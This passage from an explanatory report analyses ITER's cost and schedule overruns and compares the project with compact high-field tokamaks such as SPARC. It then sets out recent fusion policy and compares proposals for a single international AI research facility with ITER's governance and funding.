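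- Changes to what Europe must deliver, such as the buildings for radioactive components, could affect innovation.
- Euratom and France might not be able to keep paying the higher contributions.

Research is due to start two and a half years before the French deadline, but deuterium-tritium operation is planned for two years after it. France would presumably extend the deadline, since it hosts ITER and helps pay for it. The treaty extension is less certain because it needs a unanimous vote.

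Money is the more immediate problem. By the end of 2025 Fusion for Energy had paid €12.2 billion and expected to pay another €15.5 billion. If spread evenly to 2042, the remaining payments would average about €870 million a year in 2025 prices, 12% more than it received from Euratom, France and its other members in 2025. It will need more than this average in some years, because construction spending comes first. Europe offered to make up to 16 of the 48 additional gyrotrons to reduce its cash payments, but the orders went to Japan and Russia.

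Fusion for Energy accepted that it needed to record the new risks better. It also replied that the tungsten wall and simpler buildings for radioactive parts would reduce some costs, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

The Commission has since reviewed the 2021 decision that set Fusion for Energy's current budget. InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación intermedia Empresa Común Europea para el ITER* (2026) lists this interim evaluation as COM(2026) 528, dated 1 October 2026. The decision authorised €5.56 billion for 2021 to 2027, and later cuts removed €1.05 billion. The Commission wants to double Euratom's funding in the next seven-year budget. According to Feore, the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, acknowledged in December 2026 that even this would not be enough for the Commission's wider fusion plans.

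### What caused the growth

The cost estimate tripled between 2001 and 2010, when work on the buildings was only starting. Defective parts, the pandemic and the regulator's 2022 refusal came too late to have contributed to that increase. Inflation of 2% a year would have added about €1 billion. Most of the other €9 billion of the increase probably came from a design that was far less complete than members had believed, the cost of dividing the work among the seven members, and a first estimate that was too low. Metal and construction prices may also have contributed. No published account splits the increase among these causes.

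Changes made for physics reasons had a small direct cost by comparison. Those from the 2007 design review cost at most 4% of the 2001 estimate. The 48 additional gyrotrons would cost about €160 million at the price Europe expected to pay for its own. But a late change to a coil or a heating system can force engineers to redesign a building, and the project's accounts would not attribute that cost to physics. Fusion for Energy calls changes in requirements "a major problem" of previous years. They now seem to matter less, since the reserve fund that compensates Fusion for Energy for them paid it under €6 million in each of 2024 and 2025, less than 1% of its revenue.

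The cost of split procurement is the hardest to estimate because nobody has priced an ITER bought by a single central body. Bernard Bigot's figure of tens of millions of euros is tiny compared with the total, but it covers only the exchanges over design changes, not duplicate production lines or the time lost to late parts.

Deuterium-tritium operation has slipped by twelve years since 2013. Eight of those years were added to the schedule in 2016, before the pandemic and before the project had to repair the vessel and the thermal shield. The unfinished design, late buildings and unrealistic earlier schedule explain those eight years much better than the pandemic or the repairs do.

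The other four years of delay had several overlapping causes. *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (Science|Business, 2024) cites the pandemic, faulty components and the regulator, and quotes Barabaschi's admission that the project could have foreseen some of the difficulties "a little bit better". The 2016 schedule had no spare time to absorb any of these problems. Because they overlapped, any estimate of how many months each one added is a guess. For example, welding could not have started during the repairs even with the regulator's permission. The 2024 plan also recovered some time by dropping the early plasma test, so four years may understate the delay these problems caused.

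Fusion for Energy now puts the effect of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine on prices at €224 million in 2008 values, about 1% of Europe's total estimate. This excludes the cost of time lost while factories were closed. No figures have been published for that lost time, the repairs or regulation, and the €5 billion announced in 2024 does not separate them.

Late funding is as much a result of ITER's delays as a cause of them. Fusion for Energy's budget was cut in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and France paid €60 million in 2024 instead of the planned €127 million, with the rest due by 2027. But in 2023 Fusion for Energy managed to commit only 70% of the money available to it. A project that is behind schedule cannot always spend its budget, which makes the budget easier to cut, and those cuts can then cause more delays when the work picks up.

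### ITER beside other large projects

The size of ITER's overrun depends heavily on the starting point. ENR reported in 2020 that the project was about 50% over earlier estimates, but the overrun is many times larger when measured from the 2001 design. Europe's present share of that design's €5 billion cost would have been €2.3 billion, or about €2.6 billion in 2008 prices. Fusion for Energy now expects to spend €16 billion on construction in the same prices, six times as much. Some of that pays for the agency's own staff and for risks that may never occur, but excluding these would not change the comparison much.

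*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, compares thousands of projects, measuring inflation-adjusted costs from the decision to build. The average overrun was 120% for nuclear power stations, 157% for Olympic Games and 238% for nuclear waste storage. Measured the same way from its 2001 estimate, ITER's overrun is about 500%, and the machine is unfinished. Measured from Europe's 2010 estimate, it is around 150%, which is bad but ordinary for this kind of work. The 2001 estimate is the fairer starting point, because governments signed the treaty on the basis of it. However, most of the other projects were of a type that someone had built before.

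CERN's Large Hadron Collider came far closer to its budget and schedule than ITER has. In the mid-1990s CERN budgeted 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator and planned to start it in 2005. A review in 2001 found an overrun of about 480 million francs, or 18%. The first beams circulated in September 2008, and an electrical fault then stopped the machine for more than a year.

CERN probably benefited from its structure, in which one laboratory with its own cash budget ran the project and bought most of the parts. But CERN also had decades of experience with large accelerators, could reuse a 27-kilometre tunnel, and left its own staff out of its budget figure. ITER had none of these advantages, so the comparison cannot show how much of ITER's overrun a central budget would have prevented.

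## 2015 to 2026: stronger magnets and smaller tokamaks

In 2015, with ITER's magnets already in production, Brandon Sorbom and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a design for a tokamak called ARC. It would produce about as much fusion power as ITER from a ring with a radius of 3.3 metres, compared with ITER's 6.2. The plasma physics was fairly conventional. ARC could be smaller because its magnets would use a superconductor that nobody could make in useful lengths when ITER's designers settled on their design in 2001. Sorbom and others founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems in 2018 to exploit this material. The company is now finishing a smaller test machine, SPARC, at Devens in Massachusetts, which could reach a gain of 10 more than a decade before ITER does.

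### Why niobium-tin stops near 13 tesla

A superconductor carries current without resistance only up to a limit, which falls as the temperature or the surrounding magnetic field rises. ITER's niobium-tin toroidal coils work at up to 11.8 tesla, and Barabaschi gives close to 13 for the central solenoid. Small laboratory magnets of the same material have passed 20 tesla, so the limit for large coils is practical. In a stronger field each strand can carry less current, so the coil needs more strands. The force on the strands grows with the square of the field, so the coil also needs more steel, and the strands and steel all have to fit into the hole in the middle of the ring. Niobium-tin is also brittle and carries less current under strain.

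High-temperature superconductors tolerate much stronger fields than niobium-tin. Fusion companies mostly use REBCO (rare-earth barium copper oxide), a ceramic film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a metal tape. It superconducts up to about −180 °C, compared with −255 °C for niobium-tin, and still carries large currents in a 20-tesla field at around −253 °C. The main constraint then becomes the strength of the steel supporting the coils, because the magnetic pressure on a coil nearly triples, from 55 megapascals at 11.8 tesla to 159 at 20.

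In September 2021 MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a D-shaped REBCO coil about 3 metres tall, and it reached 20 tesla. Shankland (2026) recalls in the company's own account, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that reviewers of the early SPARC plans had worried more about the magnets than the plasma. The test led to a $1.8 billion funding round. It also exposed a weakness when part of the coil overheated and melted after engineers deliberately cut the power. In 2024 a test of a second model coil proved the pulsed type of magnet that SPARC needs for its central solenoid.

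### The fourth-power rule

The usual argument for strong magnets starts from the fusion power in each cubic metre of plasma. It depends on the square of the fuel density, n, multiplied by a reaction rate that rises roughly as the square of the temperature, T, between 10 and 20 keV. The power density therefore grows as n²T², which is the square of the plasma's pressure, p. Physicists compare that pressure with the pressure of the magnetic field, B:

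$$\beta = \frac{p}{B^2/2\mu_0}$$

Here μ₀ is a constant of nature. Instabilities limit β, the pressure ratio, to a few per cent in a conventional tokamak. Replacing p with β and B gives

$$\frac{P_{\text{fus}}}{V} \propto n^2T^2 \propto p^2 \propto \beta^2 B^4$$

Doubling the magnetic field gives sixteen times the fusion power density if the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same. This calculation uses the field in the middle of the plasma, which is weaker than the field at the coil. *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation* (Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 tesla at the coil gives about 12 in the plasma. SPARC's design value is 12.2 tesla and ITER's is 5.3, so at the same pressure ratio SPARC could have up to (12.2/5.3)⁴, or 28 times, ITER's power density.

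| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Major radius | 6.2 m | 1.85 m |
| Field in the plasma | 5.3 T | 12.2 T |
| Plasma current | 15 MA | 8.7 MA |
| Plasma volume | 840 m³ | about 21 m³ |
| Fusion power | 500 MW | 140 MW |
| Power density | 0.6 MW/m³ | 6.7 MW/m³ |
| Pressure ratio β | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Plasma gain | 10 | about 11 |
| Length of burn | 300–500 s | about 10 s |

SPARC's volume in the table assumes that its plasma is as elongated as ITER's. On these figures, its power density is 11 times ITER's, not 28, mainly because SPARC's designers chose a pressure ratio (β) about half of ITER's. *Core performance predictions in projected SPARC first-campaign plasmas with nonlinear CGYRO* (2024) notes that this keeps the plasma reasonably far from its stability limits. Halving β would by itself reduce the factor of 28 to between 6 and 7, so SPARC must have some other advantage. Probably its pressure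 is more concentrated in the centre, where most of the fusion happens, and less helium dilutes its fuel.

The rule also overstates what a stronger field can do in a machine of fixed size. It gives the fusion power at a chosen pressure, but not whether the plasma will hold enough heat to reach that pressure. Butt and colleagues compared the best results from four tokamaks and found that fusion power followed the plasma current much more closely than the field, growing roughly as the square of the current. Doubling the field allows twice the current in the same vessel, which by this fit means about four times the power. They recover the fourth power by holding the current per square metre constant, but then the plasma has to get bigger too. The fit gives 87 megawatts for SPARC and 256 for ITER, well below both designs. It has only seven data points and one variable, so neither number is a reliable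 forecast.

A strong field still matters a great deal because it lets a small plasma carry a large current safely. For a plasma of ITER's shape producing 500 megawatts, Butt and colleagues calculate a radius of about 6.3 metres with niobium-tin magnets, almost exactly ITER's size, and 2.8 metres with REBCO magnets. The smaller plasma would have about a tenth of the volume.

### SPARC's design and construction

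SPARC's closest predecessor is MIT's Alcator C-Mod. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) marks ten years since C-Mod's run on 30 September 2016, when its average plasma pressure passed 2 atmospheres, a record for a tokamak. SPARC's design implies an average pressure of about 7 atmospheres.

The designers set out SPARC's physics in seven papers in 2020. They aimed for a gain above 2 and predicted about 11 if confinement matched the formula used to design ITER. Later projections range from 8 to 11. These assume that the plasma's edge pressure is as high as in an H-mode with edge bursts, and that operators can control the bursts well enough for the machine to survive them.

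The team plans to end its first campaign with a deuterium-tritium pulse at a gain above 1. Shankland says it could do this at full field in the ordinary low-confinement state or at a weaker field in H-mode. Phil Snyder, who leads the company's plasma physics, says SPARC has "some margin" because its designers aimed for a gain above 10. Butt and colleagues are less confident about the low-confinement route. They cite simulations in which it passes breakeven only with edge conditions near the best that C-Mod achieved, and call it "a daunting task for any machine".

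In 2024 Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to finish building SPARC in 2025 and produce first plasma in 2026. In August 2026 its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company had tested 13 of the 18 toroidal coils and expected to start operating "in coming months". First plasma therefore looks more likely in 2027 than in 2026. A delay of about a year would be much shorter than ITER's.

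Investors continued to back the company in July with another $1 billion, the largest funding round for any fusion company since its own in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). In September it placed its largest single order for REBCO tape with the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura, this time for ARC power plants (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).

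### BEST and other small tokamaks

China is building a compact tokamak in Hefei called BEST, the Burning Plasma Experimental Superconducting Tokamak. It has a radius of about 3.6 metres and a field of about 6 tesla, only slightly stronger than ITER's. Unlike SPARC, it relies mainly on conventional superconductors. In 2025 its builders aimed to complete it in 2027, which means it could begin experiments soon after SPARC.

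A common rule of thumb for a burning plasma is that the field in tesla times the radius in metres should be at least 20. The product is 23 for SPARC, 22 for BEST and 33 for ITER. BEST shows that a country can attempt a burning plasma in a much smaller machine than ITER without new magnets, if it accepts less fusion power and a smaller margin. Some of ITER's size is therefore due to its higher power and larger margin rather than its superconductor.

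Since 2024, Energy Singularity, a company in Shanghai, has run a small tokamak whose magnets are all high-temperature superconducting. The tokamak's magnetic field is far too weak for significant fusion, but its operation shows that a complete set of these magnets can confine a plasma.

### The case that ITER is obsolete

ITER's critics have a strong argument about its magnets. A team starting today would probably use REBCO in at least some of the coils, and could hope to match ITER's fusion power with a plasma a tenth as large.

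ITER could not easily switch superconductors. The members had divided the coils among themselves by 2006, and a different superconductor would have meant renegotiating that division and changing the dimensions of almost every other component. By the time a large REBCO coil worked in 2021, ITER's conductor was complete and assembly had begun. A private company that was the sole owner of its design could wait for the new material and build around it.

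Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised $4 billion in total (Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026)), less than a tenth of the likely cost of building ITER. That money pays for work on ARC as well as SPARC, but SPARC isn't finished and has a much narrower purpose than ITER.

This is a stronger criticism of the machine than of the decision in 2001. Nobody then could have promised that REBCO would work in large coils, and proof was twenty years away. With hindsight, waiting for it would have delayed the project less than it seems, since ITER's main result is now due in 2044, but the members did not know that either. A fairer criticism is that the project had no point at which it could compare its design with newer technology and stop, or build something else.

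### The same confinement formula

The uncertainty in IPB98(y,2), the confinement formula used to size ITER, also applies to compact machines. Butt and colleagues tested which kind of formula, fitted to results from earlier tokamaks, would have best predicted confinement in each new one. Formulas with only three or four variables did best, and they predict poorer confinement for SPARC. The table also shows the resulting gain, calculated from the relation between confinement and gain in the section on the 2001 design.

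| Formula | SPARC's confinement time | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| IPB98(y,2) | 0.77 s | 11 |
| Three variables, with a penalty for metal walls | 0.68 s | 7 |
| Four variables, with the same kind of penalty | 0.58 s | 4.5 |
| Fit to metal-walled tokamaks only | 0.52 s | 3.5 |

SPARC stays well above breakeven in every row, but reaches a burning plasma only in the top two. ITER does slightly worse. For ITER's values, the three-variable formula predicts an energy confinement time of 2.9 seconds, a fifth below the original forecast, and a gain of about 5.

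SPARC's advantage is that its radius lies between those of ASDEX Upgrade and JET, so the forecast does not require extrapolating confinement beyond the size of existing machines. The forecast still depends on how a plasma behaves at a combination of magnetic field and current that no tokamak has reached.

### Heat, forces and the missing blanket

*The separatrix operational space of next-step fusion experiments* (2024) estimates that about 20 megawatts will cross the edge of SPARC's plasma, a fifth as much as in ITER. But on existing tokamaks, the channel that carries this heat narrows as the poloidal field rises, and SPARC's poloidal field will be twice ITER's. If this trend holds, the channel will be about half a millimetre wide, and the heat will leave through less than a hundredth of a square metre, making it about a third more intense than in ITER. SPARC has to withstand this for only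 ten seconds at a time, but a compact power plant would have several times the fusion power and could not stop to cool down.

Edge bursts are also a danger, since SPARC's main experiment is well within the range where large bursts occur. Operators can try to suppress them with the coils that correct errors in the magnetic field. They could also run with an edge nearly three times as dense. Experiments on ASDEX Upgrade suggest that small, almost continuous losses would then replace the large bursts.

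In a disruption, the magnetic forces on each square metre of structure grow with the square of the field, so they could be about five times as large in SPARC as in ITER. SPARC's current could also collapse about twelve times faster, because the collapse time depends on the plasma's cross-section, which is smaller in SPARC. But runaway electrons multiply much less at SPARC's 8.7 million amperes than at ITER's 15 million.

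The most serious objection is that a power plant needs room for a tritium-breeding blanket between the plasma and the coils. Barabaschi estimates that the blanket must be about 1.3 metres thick, and SPARC has no room for one that size on the inner side of its ring. Butt and colleagues estimate that a plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power needs a radius of around 4 metres, but they leave the blanket out and call the result a crude lower bound. Putting 1.3 metres of blanket between the plasma and a 20-tesla coil in a machine that size would reduce the field in the plasma from 12 tesla to about 7. The plant would then have to be larger, use stronger coils or have a thinner blanket.

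Barabaschi also warns that "smaller is not always cheaper", because tightly packed systems are hard to assemble and a change to one forces changes to others. ITER's history supports the second point, but it is not good evidence for building large machines either. He acknowledges that ITER's costs are nearly ten times what widespread use would allow, and writes that future designers should reconsider the strength of the field. He seems to object more to the promised dates than to strong magnets.

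SPARC also draws heavily on public research. Its forecasts rely on the international confinement database and on a model of the plasma edge that physicists also use for ITER. Its defences against bursts and disruptions draw on experiments prompted by ITER's problems. Private companies can now also buy the expertise ITER's suppliers have with large coils and vessels, though it is hard to trace how much SPARC has gained from them.

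### What SPARC could settle

| Result from SPARC | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Gain above 1 | REBCO coils work in a tokamak with substantial fusion power | Whether confinement matches the formula, since a gain of 1 needs much less |
| A confinement time near 0.77 or 0.55 seconds | Whether metal walls reduce confinement at high field and current | Whether confinement keeps improving up to ITER's size |
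| Gain of 5 or more | How a plasma behaves when it supplies most of its own heat | How to control it for minutes as helium builds up |
| The width of the heat channel | Whether it keeps narrowing at a stronger poloidal field | Whether ITER's turbulence will widen it, since SPARC's current is lower |
| Disruptions at 8.7 million amperes | Whether the defences work beyond JET's current | Runaway electrons at 15 million amperes |

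If SPARC reached a gain of 10, ITER would no longer be the only route to that result. ITER would still offer long pulses, tests of tritium breeding and a trial of remote maintenance, and its members would have to decide whether those justify the remaining cost. SPARC's main experiments will probably take place before the October 2036 deadline for extending the ITER treaty, so members should have the evidence in time.

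Disappointing results from SPARC would not necessarily strengthen the case for ITER. If a magnet failed or the divertor melted, ITER's larger and gentler design would look wiser. But ITER would probably share the problem if the cause were poor confinement.

### How governments have responded

The Congressional Research Service reports that private companies raised nearly $9 billion for fusion between 2021 and 2025, and that most companies surveyed recently expect a commercially viable plant by 2035. The US Energy Department's October 2025 roadmap therefore focuses public money on the materials, fuel and test facilities these companies will need.

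ITER has also moved to work more closely with private fusion companies. Its Council backed this in late 2023, and the project held its first workshop for them at Cadarache in May 2024. Barabaschi writes that ITER is releasing simulation software as open source and wants to share what its manufacturers have learned. This software and knowledge could be among ITER's more useful products, since the project may produce its main result after its competitors do.

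France published a ten-year fusion roadmap in November 2026. World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026) reports that the plan relies on ITER, the WEST tokamak and Laser Mégajoule, a laser facility. The government wants to double the number of students in relevant fields and have the technologies for a European pilot plant ready by 2035. ITER is due to start research in 2034 and reach tenfold gain in 2044, so France no longer expects the pilot plant's designers to wait for ITER's main result.

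The European Commission went further on 2 December with the EU's first fusion strategy, COM(2026) 1170. It proposes two new test facilities for the early 2030s, one using magnets and the other lasers, neither of which would generate electricity. According to the European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026), interested member states would pay for them and build them in parallel with ITER. The Commission also wants fusion safety rules before 2030 and, by 2034, a complete framework of regulation, finance and industry in which companies could build the first commercial plants. Feore points out that 2034 is not a target for producing power.

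The strategy still includes ITER. World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026) quotes a statement that it "capitalises on EU leadership in the ITER project", and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports that the Commission proposes money for ITER in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. A new partnership with industry will receive about €154 million, half of it from Euratom. The total is less than a fifth of what Europe expects to pay towards ITER in an average year.

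The date for the magnetic facility looks optimistic. It has no site, finished design or committed funding, and SPARC will have taken about seven years to get from its design papers to first plasma even though it largely had all three. A publicly funded magnetic pilot facility could easily both support commercial fusion and compete with it. The Fusion Industry Association, which represents private companies, welcomed the strategy but insisted that public investment must support commercial fusion, "not compete with it".

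## Proposals for a single international AI facility, compared with ITER

ITER's members share one machine because none of them wanted to pay for it alone. Several authors have proposed a similar project for artificial intelligence, in which governments would pool money, computers and researchers instead of leaving the most advanced systems to competing companies. The project could build highly capable AI, research alignment (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), or do both. Most of these proposals are modeled on CERN, and few mention ITER.

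### Four proposals

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a four-step project. Companies and countries would first build chips and data centres secure enough to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would then pool their safety research and agree on conditions for going further. Only then would they combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to train AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute weaker versions around the world. Brundage mentions ITER once, in a list of possible analogies that also includes the International Space Station.

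The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has worked out a European version. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) estimates its cost at €31.5 billion over three years, including €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each with two AI processors, €11.5 billion for buildings, cooling and networks, and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design of the institution. It would run many risky research programmes for five to seven years each, and a success rate of one in ten would be satisfactory.

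The research group Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detail about who would hold power. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes and eight other founders would share 15%, giving them together just enough for the two-thirds majority that major decisions require. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Forethought calls the design tentative and does not mention ITER.

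Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a much looser idea. At Davos in January 2026, he spoke of "an international CERN equivalent for AI" in which the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He gave no budget, site or list of members. By July he was promoting a different institution. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for an American standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most advanced models before release. He hoped it would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This body would need computers for large-scale tests, but it would not build AI.

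| Proposal | Main work | Members | Who pays | Where the computers stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Safety research, then very capable AI | Companies and countries, with the US early, China later and ideally everyone | Companies and governments, in shares still to be settled | Possibly several sites |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Both, with at least 25% of resources for foundational research | EU and associated countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | The EU, governments and private partners | One to five campuses |
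| Forethought | Very capable AI, with safety testing | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies | Members, in money or in kind, in return for equity | Half in the US, half in other founding countries |
| Hassabis at Davos | The final steps to AGI | Ideally worldwide | Not specified | Not specified |

### CERN as a model

CERN's cash budget and central laboratory set it apart from ITER in the areas where ITER had the most trouble. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, each CERN member sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has a single vote. Decisions require a simple majority. Petropoulos and colleagues write that members commit to contributing funds for at least seven years. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists further reasons for CERN's success, including its treaty and its independence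 from companies, which CERN protects by accepting only public money.

The detailed AI plans copy little of this. Forethought's plan would give one country a majority, and Petropoulos and colleagues would weight votes partly by investment and accept private money. They also reject CERN's legal form because a new treaty organisation takes years to set up. They prefer an EU joint undertaking, and note that EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed. But EuroHPC then struggled to hire, and auditors found it had only 36 staff. Fusion for Energy, which buys Europe's parts of ITER, is also a joint undertaking, though under the separate Euratom treaty. The legal form may help a project start quickly, but it does not prevent later delays.

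An international AI project has good reason to depart from CERN's equal voting rules. Particle physics has little immediate military or commercial value, so a large country risks little by accepting the same vote as a small one. Forethought assumes that the United States would not join an AI project on those terms. If that is right, the project can have CERN's budget and central laboratory, but probably not its equal votes.

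### Committing before the science is settled

ITER's governments committed to a target based on a formula fitted to smaller tokamaks. AI developers similarly use scaling laws, fitted to earlier models, to forecast how performance improves with more data and computing power. Juijn and colleagues cite these laws as a reason to buy computers before anyone knows which research method will work best. AI developers can check the forecasts as they gradually increase the size of their models, but ITER has to go in one step to twice the radius of the largest tokamak in its data. Many AI experiments also take only weeks, whereas ITER's main result is due 43 years after its design.

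The comparison is less reassuring for alignment, because scaling laws predict how capable a larger model will be, not whether people will be able to control it. Juijn and colleagues call trustworthy AI an unsolved scientific problem and would divide the work among three to ten programmes because any one might fail. Brundage would slow the project if safety research fell short of what its members had agreed, but admits that outside competitors would limit how long it could wait. Both plans allow more room for failure than ITER, whose members put nearly all their money into one machine.

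### Computers wear out, but managers can replace them

ITER committed to its superconductor before a better one was ready, but an AI project could change its equipment many times. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years, so a data centre would go through about eight sets between ITER's 2001 design and its first research in 2034. Chips and servers are also modular, and Chatham House thinks this could let AI infrastructure grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects. If the research failed, the project could rent its computers to companies and universities, as Juijn and colleagues suggest, whereas a failed tokamak would have no similar second use.

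The disadvantage is that the members have to keep paying for new chips as long as the facility operates. Replacing 200,000 superchips every four years would cost €3.25 billion a year at the price Juijn and colleagues assumed, even if the facility never grew.

Security could also recreate some of ITER's problem. Brundage wants governments to push for chips that protect a model while it runs, because the secure parts of present chips are too small for a full-size model. If the members designed special chips and built their data centres around them, they could be left with slow hardware as commercial chips improved. Standard chips would avoid that risk but would protect models less well against theft.

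### Payment in kind and yearly budgets

Forethought's draft treaty lets members contribute "financing and/or in-kind services or products", which would presumably include chips and data centres. In-kind contributions would do less harm than they did at ITER if members supplied standard equipment, because engineers can test a batch of chips separately, like ITER's superconductor, and do not have to fit it to another country's steel.

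The greater risk is that every member asks for its own data centre. Juijn and colleagues warn that spreading the chips across all member countries would make large training runs very inefficient, because the chips have to exchange data at high speed. They would allow five campuses at most. Petropoulos and colleagues would give the other countries research programmes at their own laboratories, much as Europe gave Japan extra work when Japan gave up the ITER site.

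Yearly budgets could cause more trouble. Congress has often paid less than planned towards the American share of ITER, which will cost about $6.5 billion in total. Forethought expects the largest AI training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would owe at least $520 billion for one such run, 80 times its whole contribution to ITER. Forethought acknowledges that raising so much might be politically difficult.

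Equity makes payment more attractive, because members would share the profits. ITER's members get knowledge and orders for their factories, but no dividend. Longer commitments would also help, but they wouldn't fully protect funding. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time and still cut Fusion for Energy's money partway through. Late payments would matter more than they did at ITER, because an AI project that missed a year of new chips could fall behind its competitors.

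### Leaving with the results

ITER's members have stayed together even during a war because they need one another's parts. Chip manufacturing creates a similar dependence. Brundage notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of an essential chipmaking machine. Forethought includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the founders for this reason, and suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold equipment if the United States tried to build AGI alone.

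That dependence could end once the model exists, because a member with access to the model's weights can copy them, which is not possible with a tokamak. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the weights, "if technically feasible", and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Leaders of every founding country would also have switches to shut down the data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it succeeds, but they are untried.

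In June 2026 a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios. If a joint project had half its computers in the United States, other members might worry about similar orders, and the project would need protection against them. Brundage is unsure how to handle military uses, and considers both excluding them and allowing defensive work.

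Petropoulos and colleagues want clear rules for suspending and expelling members, which ITER's treaty lacks. Such rules are useful only if the project can continue without the country it expels. A European AI project could probably replace one small member's funding. The project Forethought proposes could not easily expel the United States, which would hold most of the votes and half the computers.

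### Rivals who are already ahead

ITER had no serious private rival until its magnets were in production, but an international AI project would start behind private companies. Petropoulos and colleagues cited Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that had announced $100 billion for American data centres but had not yet secured the money. The European plan would spend about $12 billion a year, roughly a seventh of Microsoft's figure.

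AI also advances faster than governments usually negotiate. When Juijn and colleagues wrote their report in 2024, an AI system had recently fallen one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. By comparison, ITER's partners were deadlocked over a site for 18 months.

Juijn and colleagues accept that Europe cannot beat American companies by using the same methods, and propose funding approaches that those companies neglect. This is a sensible use of public money, but it leaves the project dependent on companies for access to the best models. Chatham House warns that companies may not want to share them, and that researchers may not want to work somewhere behind the leading edge.

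Brundage and Forethought would bring the companies into the project. Forethought would also restrict training outside it. Members would need approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and countries that refused to stop training such models would lose access to AI-related trade. ITER has never needed such power over competitors. If SPARC reaches a gain of 10 first, ITER's members lose part of the reason for their project but gain useful evidence. A joint AI project would fail at its most important task if a careless competitor built dangerous AI first.

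### Alignment has no equivalent of Q

ITER's main goal is a ratio that any physicist can check, but alignment has no agreed measure of this kind. Forethought's treaty defines a model as safe if developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control, but sets no threshold. Brundage suggests that experts, governments and the public could agree on an acceptable risk of catastrophe for moving to the next level of capability, such as one in a million. They would also have to agree on what counts as a rigorous estimate of it.

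Without a measure of success, managers have a reason to favour work with visible results. Petropoulos and colleagues expect resources to drift towards "quick wins and immediate applications", so they would reserve at least a quarter for foundational research, such as finding out how models reach their answers. The reserve would guarantee that this research is attempted, but it would not show whether the research is succeeding.

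Hassabis proposes that the standards body revise its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own, so that companies could not tune their models to pass. That suits a fast-moving field, but members of a long project would find it hard to judge progress against a changing target. ITER's target has stayed the same since 2001, so its members can measure its delays.

### Should a treaty come first?

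Critics of a joint laboratory can argue that the urgent problem is enforcement, not a shortage of research. A new European laboratory would add another developer without restraining the existing ones. A merger of the leading companies would reduce competition, but the companies would first have to agree to stop working separately. On this view, governments should set limits on dangerous AI and create an agency to verify compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, before starting any joint research.

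The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, proposes creating both institutions together. Countries could import large numbers of AI chips only if they signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices, and a single facility would carry out the most advanced training runs. Brundage adds that joint work on secure chips could make new agreements possible, because governments would have better ways to check where chips are and how their owners use them.

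Brundage also considers the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear energy. AI may be easier to control because few companies can make the necessary equipment, but Brundage concedes that a joint AI project could fail in the same way.

These replies support Forethought's plan, which already includes a treaty with limits, more than the European plan, which would bind nobody outside it. But a combined agreement has to settle limits, shares, votes and sites together. ITER's negotiators took five years to reach an agreement that placed no limits on anyone's other research. Agreeing on limits first would leave governments with fewer things to bargain over.

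Even that could be slow. *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (Axios, 2025) reported Hassabis's view that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach. His 2026 plan starts with one country, which makes it quicker to set up but postpones the problem of getting other nations to agree.

### One site or many groups?

Researchers do not know which alignment methods will work, so the leaders of a central project could spend too much on the ones they favour. Many small groups could try more ideas, share their tools and results, and combine when they had reason to. Chatham House thinks AI safety may need more distributed work than particle physics does, and suggests that the best safety research may happen inside companies, close to the systems it studies.

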